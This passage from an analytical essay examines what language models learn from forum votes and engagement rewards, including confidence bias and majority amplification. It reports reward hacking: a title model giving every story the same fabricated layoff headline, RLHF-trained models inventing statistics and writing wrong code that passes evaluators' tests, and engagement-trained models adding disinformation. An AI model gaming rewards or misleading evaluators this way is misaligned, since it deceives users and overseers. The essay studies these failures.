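The experts' written reasons suggest what voters might miss. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of these reasons with 50 from non-expert workers who had judged answers for an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the workers 20 times. The workers more often chose answers for being concise or specific, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. Forum voters may know more than hired workers, particularly on specialized sites, but most readers of r/explainlikeimfive are there because they don't know the answer.

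### Insecure code on Stack Overflow

Computer security offers a firmer test, because experts can check code against published standards. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined Stack Overflow answers containing Java security code and labeled 785 secure and 644 insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

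In Fischer and colleagues' data, an answer's votes are almost no help in telling whether its code is secure. They conclude that insecure answers attract higher scores, but when they compared the answers' ranks, they found no significant difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average. Askers also accepted secure and insecure answers at nearly the same rate, 38% and 37%.

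The main reason is probably that voters judge what they can see. Many of the insecure answers address a common problem in which a program fails to connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate. The simplest fix is to make the program accept every certificate. The error message disappears, so the answer seems to work, but the program no longer has protection against an impostor. A proper fix takes more code and effort. Among answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure.

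An answer can also keep its upvotes after its advice has become dangerous. Several of the oldest insecure answers used methods that researchers did not show to be broken until 2011 or 2012, so they may have been good advice when they were written.

These results don't directly show what a preference model would learn. Fischer and colleagues compared answers to different questions, and the insecure answers appeared in threads with about twice as many views. A preference model compares answers to the same question, and in that comparison a secure answer might do better or worse than an insecure one. The researchers also included only code that appeared in more than one place on the site.

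*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, a 2017 study, examined insecure code from Stack Overflow that ended up in Android apps. Insecure answers with a security warning had significantly higher scores than those without one. Voters may have appreciated the warnings, or popular answers may have attracted more people who knew enough to give one.

Many insecure answers came with no warning. Fischer and colleagues found their largest group of near-identical insecure snippets in 32 answers, 13 of which askers had accepted. In 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor its comments mentioned any danger. A preference model trained on those threads would have to learn from other sources that the code was unsafe, and the votes would not train it to give that information any weight.

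## What models trained on karma and engagement rewards have learned

A few researchers have tested directly what models learn from votes, which research on voters can only suggest. They trained models on a vote-based reward or on an *engagement reward*, a broader term for any score built from likes, replies, shares or the choices of a simulated audience. The experiments are small, and none used a model as capable as a current assistant.

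### Six models trained on Reddit karma

The fullest test is the KARMA experiment by Scott and Roberts of Tennessee Tech University. They wanted models that could sense when a reply should be funny, gentle or formal, and they expected karma to reflect that skill. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 Reddit communities. They labeled each comment as rewarded or not, rather than pairing it with a rival. A comment counted as rewarded if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to.

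This rule adjusts for the size of the community, but it counts a reply with 300 points under a comment with 1,000 as a failure and a reply with 1 point under a comment with 2 as a success. That single point may be the author's own automatic vote. One-point comments are very common, so many of the "rewarded" replies may have received no votes from anyone else.

Scott and Roberts print a training example in which someone asks why people who carry all the world's knowledge in their pockets are so incurious. The rewarded reply is "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning." The reply is catchy but adds little to the two comments shown alongside it, which had already blamed easy entertainment.

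A preference model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, learned to predict these labels from the text of the thread and was right about 71% of the time on new comments. Its estimated probability that a reply would be rewarded then became the reward for six policies with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, all plain text predictors with no prior training as assistants. Each policy was trained in two separate runs, one on ordinary chat prompts and one on Reddit threads. In both runs, the policy wrote its own replies and the preference model scored them, so the policy was never trained to copy Reddit's comments.

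The KL penalty had a weight of 0.5, which is heavy for a reward that can't exceed 1. If Scott and Roberts applied it in the usual way, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 from the starting model would lose 1 point, the maximum reward. Bai and colleagues used a tiny fraction of that weight, and their rewards weren't capped at 1. Scott and Roberts's experiment is therefore better evidence about gentle optimization than about the strong optimization that causes over-optimization.

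### Humor and toxicity

The table gives the percentage of items each model judged correctly on a humor test and its score on a test of toxic language, where a lower score is better.

| Model | Humor, before | Humor, chat prompts | Humor, Reddit threads | Toxicity, before | Toxicity, chat prompts | Toxicity, Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 49.8 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 |
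| Falcon 7B | 51.2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
| LLaMA 8B | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 |
| Pythia 70M | 48.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 |
| Pythia 1B | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 49.9 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 |

All six models' humor scores rose, by between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points. If rises and falls were equally likely, all six would rise only about once in 64 tries, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. The test is to distinguish jokes from other short texts. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and the best trained model was right 53.5% of the time.

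The test also measures only whether a model recognizes humor. Scott and Roberts did not count how often the trained models joked or check whether the jokes suited the question, so their results don't show whether a model rewarded with karma would start answering serious questions with one-liners, which is the main worry about humor.

A second test of social understanding measures how well models identify the sentiment of a text. Five of the six models improved on it by up to 5.3 points after training on chat prompts, but only one did after training on Reddit threads.

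The toxicity results are more encouraging. Toxicity fell in five models after training on chat prompts and hardly changed in the sixth. It should have risen if karma mainly rewarded insults and outrage. Stereotyping scores also fell in all six models, except for stereotypes about race, where Scott and Roberts suspect that the preference model introduced its own bias.

Training on Reddit threads raised toxicity in the Falcon and LLaMA models and lowered it in the three Pythia models. Scott and Roberts conclude that exposure to Reddit's text causes the harm and that a reward learned from Reddit is much safer. That explanation doesn't fit the two smallest Pythia models, which were less toxic after training on Reddit threads than after training on chat prompts.

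The experiment did not include a run with the same prompts and algorithm but a reward unrelated to karma, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. Training a model that had only learned to predict text to answer polite chat prompts might make it less toxic under almost any sensible reward.

### Whether karma made the models less truthful

According to the abstract, factuality fell "across all conditions". Two tests are relevant to this claim. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, scored here as the percentage correct. TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

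| Model | MMLU, before | MMLU, chat prompts | MMLU, Reddit threads | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, chat prompts | TruthfulQA, Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 39.3 | 39.1 | 36.9 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 65.3 | 64.3 | 62.3 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 54.1 | 53.7 | 53.2 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 19.8 | 19.2 | 19.5 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
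| Pythia 1B | 23.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.3 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

MMLU scores fell in every run, mostly by less than a point. TruthfulQA scores fell in all six models after training on chat prompts. After training on Reddit threads, they fell in the Falcon and LLaMA models but rose in all three Pythia models, two of them by a lot. The abstract's claim is therefore wrong for three of the twelve runs.

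I would not read much into those three rises either, and neither should a defender of karma.

The two smaller Pythia models differ about fourteenfold in size and started nearly six points apart, yet they finished with almost the same TruthfulQA score (−5.435 and −5.436) and identical scores on the stereotyping test. It seems more likely that both models' writing broke down in the same way, or that the tables contain an error, than that the models became more honest.

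The falls in TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret, because Scott and Roberts don't explain the scale, which is not the usual percentage of true answers. Numbers of this size would fit the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a reference answer. If so, Falcon 1B's drop from −23.3 to −34.6 means that the reference answers became tens of thousands of times less probable. A model could show such a drop just by switching to a chattier style, because it would no longer phrase its answers like the reference, even if it could still produce correct ones.

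Scott and Roberts reject the explanation that training made the models forget what they knew, because MMLU scores barely changed. This is a fair argument for the Falcon and LLaMA models, but all three Pythia models scored below the 25% expected from guessing from the start, so they had almost no measurable knowledge to lose. Scott and Roberts also advise caution about LLaMA 8B, since the preference model came from the same family and may be easier for it to exploit. The clearest evidence that karma made models less truthful therefore comes from two Falcon models. It is consistent with Fischer and colleagues' finding that votes did little to distinguish good answers from bad ones on insecure code, but it is too limited to establish that the reward itself was the cause.

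### Why a better predictor of karma trained worse models

Scott and Roberts also built a second preference model that was given the subreddit name and the comment's date and time. It predicted karma better, with accuracy and two related measures rising by about 3% to 4%. But when Falcon 1B was trained on this model's reward, its humor score dropped to 49.1%, below where it started, and its toxicity rose to 0.100, more than double the figure under the simpler preference model.

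They attribute this to *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on an easy clue instead of what it was meant to learn. Suppose that replies reach the 40% threshold 70% of the time on a joke forum and 40% of the time on a legal forum. If the two forums supply equal numbers of replies, a model that always predicts success on the first and failure on the second will be right 65% of the time without reading any of the replies. Its predictions are good, but they contain no information about how to write a reply.

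In principle, the extra data could have helped. A preference model that is given a comment's posting time can attribute the advantage of posting early to timing rather than wording, which is the aim of SHP's timing rule. The subreddit's name also cancels out when the model compares two replies in the same thread. But Scott and Roberts trained on single comments, so their model could lower its loss by learning differences between forums, which comparisons within a thread would not have rewarded. Chat prompts also have no subreddit or posting time. Scott and Roberts don't say what they entered in those fields when training the policy, and any value would have been unlike the preference model's training data.

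This may be why naming the subreddit did harm here but helped Kumar and colleagues, who trained on pairs from the same thread and supplied the right subreddit.

The evidence for harm comes from a single model. In Pythia 1B, the only other model that Scott and Roberts tested this way, humor fell by 0.2 points and toxicity improved to −0.018. Every other toxicity score in the experiment is positive, so the negative score may be a mistake. Still, the general lesson is consistent with the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, in which the preference model that best matched readers' choices did not produce the best policy.

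### One headline for every story

The clearest example of engagement bait comes from Kyle Corbitt, founder of OpenPipe, a company that trains specialized models. Corbitt (2025), in *How to Train Your Agent*, describes teaching a model to write titles for Hacker News, and he gives a longer account in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. He collected about 100,000 stories with their titles and votes, and trained a preference model to predict a story's score from its text and title. He then trained a second model to read new stories and propose titles, using the predicted score as its reward.

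At first this went well. The titles improved in Corbitt's own judgment, and the policy picked up local customs, such as capitalizing only the first word. Then the average predicted score jumped from about 3 to about 180. The policy had stopped reading the stories and was giving every one of them the same title, which announced that Google was laying off most of its workforce. (The share is 80% in the talk and 75% in the interview, and the two accounts also disagree about how long the training had run.)

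The preference model could detect that the headline didn't match the story, but it had not learned to penalize the mismatch. Nearly all the titles in its training data matched their stories, so the votes contained hardly any examples of readers punishing a false title. Corbitt adds that the headline probably would have collected upvotes on the real site. It might have done so once, but readers would soon have stopped upvoting it if it were repeated.

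Corbitt fixed the problem by adding a second AI judge, which compared the title with the story and gave a score of zero if the story did not support everything in the title. Training then went smoothly. X uses the same kind of gate for some of its notes. It worked here because the judge could check the title against the story.

Corbitt also argues that this kind of failure is easy to notice, because a policy that finds a trick uses it everywhere. That is true of a fake headline, but a slightly more assured tone in every answer would be just as common and much harder to spot, since each answer would look normal on its own. Corbitt's runs cost at most a few hundred dollars, so he can change the judge and start again. He suspects that a developer who found a fault at the end of a run costing hundreds of millions would wait to fix it in the next model.

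Corbitt has told this story in a talk and an interview, not in a paper with data, and it concerns titles rather than an assistant's answers. But social networks have an obvious use for models that write engaging text. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) starts from the problem that ordinary language models write posts that readers may take for advertising. It describes a social network that uses a second model to estimate how much engagement each candidate text will get and to select among them.

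### Copying comments that changed minds

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a model on a real forum, r/changemyview, though they trained it by imitation instead of with a reward. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Unlike an upvote, which records general approval, a delta records that the comment persuaded the person who held the opinion.

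*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of AI comment. For the first, the models saw only the post. For the second, they also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on earlier comments that had won deltas, so it would write in the community's style. Each time, the system drafted 16 replies, and an AI judge chose one to post.

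| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had personal details | 18% |
| AI fine-tuned on comments that won deltas | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

Training on comments the forum had rewarded roughly halved the model's success rate. The model may have learned how successful comments sound without learning what made them persuasive. Copying the members may also have lowered its success rate toward theirs, since even their best comments came from a group that rarely succeeded.

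A simpler explanation, however, is that the judge had less variety to choose from with the fine-tuned comments, which came only from GPT-4o, while the other two kinds drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The numbers are also small. The percentages cover 478 of the original 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out those that their authors or moderators had deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the comparison is between roughly 14 deltas and 27.

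The AI accounts also gathered more than 10,000 karma, but the abstract doesn't break this down by the three kinds of comment, so it's unclear from the abstract whether training on rewarded comments attracted more upvotes. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas before the researchers abandoned the study. A better version of the experiment is unlikely to follow soon. Members did not know they were arguing with AI, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning.

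### Writing for a simulated network

Simulation avoids the ethical problem, but the reward can only reflect what the designers included in the simulated audience. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to complete phrases such as "Cats are the most..." for a network of simulated users. Each user has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor), and a separate model scores each post's sentiment on the same scale. A user engages with a post only if its sentiment is within 0.2 of the user's opinion, and the user's followers then see it too. The reward combines the number of engaged users with a reading-grade formula that favors longer words and sentences.

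Suppose that 70 users have an opinion of 0.1 and 30 have an opinion of 0.9. A hostile post can reach the 70 and an enthusiastic one the 30, while a balanced post at 0.5 reaches nobody. In networks where opinion was negative, the policy learned to write negative posts instead of its usual cheerful ones, often within 80 training steps. It drew more engagement there than much larger models such as GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the network's reactions.

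Coppolillo and colleagues also trained separate policies on the Leave and Remain communities, using Twitter (now X) data on the Brexit referendum. The Remain policy wrote about trade barriers and lost jobs. The Leave policy called Brexit a turning point and invited readers to join a "historical journey". A post's text affects the simulated users only through its sentiment, so the simulation can't have rewarded that invitation as engagement bait, even though it sounds like it. For the same reason, it can't reward humor or accuracy. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning readily finds a community's existing views when the reward depends on agreement. It isn't evidence that real users engage only with posts they agree with, because the designers built that assumption into the simulation.

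### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, used a richer simulation in which the audience reads the text itself. Models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who compared two texts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The simpler of two methods trained the writing models on whichever text the majority preferred. The other also trained them to predict the audience's thoughts. Throughout, the models had instructions to stay truthful.

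The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures need translating. The first means that simulated users chose the trained model's posts over the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The second means that the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Both come from one model trained with one method, and the other results on social media are less alarming:

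| Model and training | Comparisons won | Posts with disinformation, before and after | Relative change | Relative change with a second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred posts only | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, plus audience's thoughts | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, preferred posts only | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, plus audience's thoughts | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% | −3% |

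Llama became both more popular and more accurate with training, but it still produced more disinformation than Qwen did. For the last column, El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The trained models won about as often as before, but disinformation rose in only one of four cases. The link between pleasing an audience and misinforming it evidently depends on the model and the audience.

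Some of the errors are also small. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta. The original model's post gave no number, and the trained model's post said 80. Vivid detail may help a post win, but adding details creates more chances for error.

The shift toward divisive language was more consistent. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements increased for both models, under both training methods and with both audiences. In one example, a candidate who began as a "defender of our Constitution" ended up opposing the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Such language draws a reaction without telling voters anything new about the candidate, so it is the closest these experiments come to showing a general tendency toward engagement bait.

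With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons, so they had hardly become more persuasive, but misrepresentation still rose from about 9 pitches to 15. Some of the increase may therefore come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience prefers. Training on posts picked at random would show how much of it does.

In one test, real people compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training and chose the trained version 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports using the simulation to predict which pitches people like. It doesn't show that real readers would reward false posts, because nobody ran the same test with social media posts, and the simulated users saw only the two posts, not the article behind them. El and Zou point out that real users know things about the world and can penalize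 a fabrication. On a forum, a member who knows the subject can also post a correction for later voters to read, which no audience in these simulations could do.

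## Whether vote-based rewards favor a confident tone

The worry about tone depends on three claims: readers prefer answers that sound sure, preference models learn this preference, and policies trained on those models' scores then sound surer than their accuracy justifies. Nearly all the direct tests use annotators, recruited evaluators or visitors to a chatbot website, so they are only indirect evidence about forum votes.

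### Readers penalize doubt more than they reward emphasis

There is little evidence from forums. Goyal and colleagues found that hedging slightly lowered a Reddit post's chance of a high score, but they didn't study replies. Research on persuasion partly supports their finding. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites studies in which hedges such as "perhaps" made an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, but it also cites one in which readers trusted descriptions of medical research more when they contained hedges. The effect may therefore depend on how much certainty readers expect.

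Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for confident language in four datasets used to train a public preference model. Annotators penalized hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. But they didn't reward emphasis, since phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%).

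One reason may be that a plain statement already sounds certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10%.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether good phrasing can make up for errors. Twelve programmers compared 56 pairs of answers, one from Stack Overflow and one from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, though that is only about 15 answers. The programmers said they liked the thorough explanations and well-organized, polite language.

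The paired answers also differed in length and layout, so the study can't isolate the effect of confidence. In a separate analysis of 2,000 pairs, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words than the human writers and no more words expressing certainty. If ChatGPT sounded more confident, fewer hedges are a more likely reason than added emphasis.

Readers who can't check the facts have some reason to distrust hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

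Hedging a correct answer can therefore greatly reduce its approval. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all of the incorrect statements and none of the correct ones cut people's acceptance of the incorrect statements from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on the correct ones. When the system had to estimate its own uncertainty, it also hedged some correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The overall differences in that second condition were not statistically significant.

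### How preference models score a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested the preference model trained on those four datasets, using short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a 99.7% probability of preferring the plain one, yet the annotators had chosen hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. The model's scores seem to greatly exaggerate the annotators' preference, though such short replies may be unlike its training data.

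In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) expressed confidence with numbers instead of phrases. They made two copies of each answer from a benchmark, then added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. ArmoRM and a second model consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the benchmark had rated that answer worse than the alternative it was paired with.

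The newest replication shows that the problem persists in stronger models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They first hedged only the correct answer and measured how much less often each preference model ranked it above a wrong one. They then compared hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answer, where the hedged version should rank higher.

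| Preference model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged version of a wrong answer wins, on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 6.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 28.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 2.4% |

DeBERTa is the model that Zhou and colleagues tested. The four newer models are much more accurate overall, but the hedge lowered their accuracy more than DeBERTa's. DeBERTa's accuracy had less room to fall because it is often little better than guessing.

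The bias may be easy to remove. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues calculated the difference between each preference model's average internal representation of hedged answers and its average for plain ones. They treated this difference as the direction that represents hedging and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the models favored plain wording more when they could identify the correct answer than when they couldn't.

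None of these tests used a preference model trained only on votes. Some public models were trained on data that includes votes, such as the mixture in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which includes 93,301 pairs from SHP, but it's hard to know how much of any penalty for hedging comes from Reddit's voters.

### Whether trained policies sound surer than they should

Zhou and colleagues found that the base GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and that the pattern reversed in versions trained on human preferences, except for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which still hedged more often. The Llama 2 result is especially relevant because Meta's preference data included forum votes, but the comparison can't separate the effect of those votes from that of Meta's own annotators.

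A more confident tone is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise to match it. When a well-*calibrated* model claims 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in 9 of 12 comparisons.

One of those comparisons shows that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy can shrink even as confidence grows. On school mathematics with written reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the gap fell from 44 points to 26. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%, and that its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

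Leng and colleagues reduced overconfidence by training the preference model to favor high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. On a test of common sense, this cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 17 points with ordinary reinforcement learning to 12, while accuracy stayed about the same.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

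| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After training | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, recruited evaluators' judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena visitors' choices | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, the two simplest tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. None of the rewards came from forum votes, although Arena visitors, like forum voters, pick whatever appeals to them. The programming reward was an automatic substitute for human judgment, based on the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

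The results concern persuasion in general, not only tone. The trained model invented more believable statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. A preference model with no bias against hedging could still reward these behaviors.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the other rewards. That supports their view that the flawed reward caused most of the harm. On the reading questions, however, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, not the argument for it. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a model would behave if its reward covered both accuracy and explanation.

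### Overconfidence without human approval

Later work shows that overconfidence has causes other than human approval. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models rewarded only for correct answers were more overconfident than those trained with any other reward tested. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage accurate reports of confidence. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between confidence and outcome, produced well-calibrated models.

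*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes such a penalty based on the absolute gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), but this rewards exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70% confidence, its expected penalty is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If it states 100%, the expected penalty is only 0.30. Squaring the gap changes these penalties to 0.21 and 0.30, so the model does better by stating 70%.

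*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 50% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 99% when it is 100. When $\lambda$ is 0, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know".

Reinforcement learning can also reduce overconfidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) reports that AI search agents answered without good evidence in 35.3% of cases with this training, compared with 63.1% without it.

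Recent models still often answer without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, though. The study does not trace this pattern to any particular reward.

Overconfidence can also affect how people use later answers. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, an AI helper made five emphatic errors in the first 20 rounds. In rounds where its wording matched its accuracy, players then chose correctly whether to rely on it 86% of the time, compared with 98% when the helper had instead hedged five correct answers.

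### Whether specialist forums punish confident errors

Defenders of votes can argue that specialist forums already discourage bluffing, because knowledgeable members downvote confident mistakes. In the terms of *Honesty over Accuracy*, downvotes would make the error penalty $\lambda$ greater than zero. If a confident error ends with a score of −5 and a hedged error with 0, a preference model trained on that pair learns to favor the hedged answer.

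People who answer questions on Stack Exchange seem careful about claiming certainty. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found "I'm sure" and "It must be" 104 times per million words in answers and 280 in questions. But askers sometimes use "I'm sure" for other purposes, such as showing that they belong to the group, and the count doesn't show how anyone voted.

A preference model could learn to favor confidence even from voters who judged only correctness. Suppose that assured answers are right 90% of the time and hedged ones 60%, and that voters always rank a right answer above a wrong one. In pairs with one answer of each kind, only the assured answer is right 36% of the time, and only the hedged one is right 6% of the time. If voters split evenly on the remaining pairs, the assured answer wins 65% of all pairs. A preference model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones would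 learn to add about 0.6 points for assurance.

A preference model that could always recognize the right answer would not need confident tone as a clue. The argument that vote-based rewards don't favor confidence is therefore stronger for large models such as WorldPM, whose accuracy on planted errors suggests that it would recognize many mistakes. The argument is weaker where voters miss the mistakes, as they often did with insecure code on Stack Overflow.

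### A test with matched answers

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether training on votes produces this bias. Following the method of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, researchers would write plain, hedged and emphatic versions of the same right and wrong answers. They would score them with WorldPM-72B, which was trained only on Stack Exchange votes, and with a similar model trained only on Reddit votes. Training another copy of the same base model on paid comparisons would show whether votes reduce or increase the bias.

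The most informative measure would be the plain version's score minus the hedged version's, calculated separately for right and wrong answers. If the difference is equally positive for both, the preference model rewards tone. If it disappears or reverses on wrong answers, the model has learned to penalize confident errors. Researchers should also separate questions where the model can identify the right answer from those where it can't, since it is most likely to reward confident wording on the second kind.

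The test should also include more than one type of hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" gives readers very little information, while "this works only in version 3 or later" is a qualification an expert might add, so forum users could downvote the first and upvote the second.

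## How majority views and political slant enter a vote-based reward

On political questions, readers may upvote an answer because they already agree with it. If most of a forum's members share a political view, the votes will favor answers that express it, and a preference model will learn to score those answers higher. Standard training on those scores can then produce a policy that expresses the majority view almost every time, even if only a modest majority of voters hold it.

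### From 60% to 98%

Suppose a question has two equally well-written answers, one for view A and one for view B, and 60% of voters prefer A. Suppose also that each voter's choice enters the training data as a separate comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits best when it predicts a 60% chance that A wins, which fixes the gap between the scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

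Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average score minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the probabilities that the policy states each view after training, and $\pi^0_A$ and $\pi^0_B$ the probabilities before. At the best compromise, moving a little more probability from B to A gains nothing. The move would raise the average score in proportion to $r_A - r_B$, and it would raise the penalty in proportion to $\lambda$ times the difference between $\ln(\pi_A/\pi^0_A)$ and $\ln(\pi_B/\pi^0_B)$. Setting the two equal gives

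$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = \frac{\pi^0_A}{\pi^0_B} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any number of answers. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

If the policy starts at even odds and the penalty weight is 1, the odds after training are 1.5 to 1, and the policy outputs A 60% of the time, matching the share of voters who favor A. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the policy outputs A 98% of the time. The table shows how often it outputs A for other majorities and weights.

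| Voters who prefer A | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The KL penalty does little to keep a policy from dropping B, because the policy can stop stating B without writing anything unusual. Going from an even split between A and B to always stating A produces a divergence of only $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The divergence in Bai and colleagues' training typically stayed below 100, a range that easily allows such a change. These figures describe the end point of training, though, and a real run may stop well before it.

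The starting policy matters mainly when the penalty is heavy. If the policy first states A 30% of the time, training raises that to 39% with a penalty weight of 1 and to 96% with a weight of 0.1.

Best-of-N sampling amplifies the majority view less than reinforcement learning does if the drafts also differ in other ways. Suppose that each of 16 drafts is equally likely to state A or B, and that features unrelated to the view spread the scores with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring draft then states A about 67% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the effects of those other features cancel out if they vary in the same way among answers for A and answers for B, so the policy still states A 98% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

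### Vote totals hide the minority

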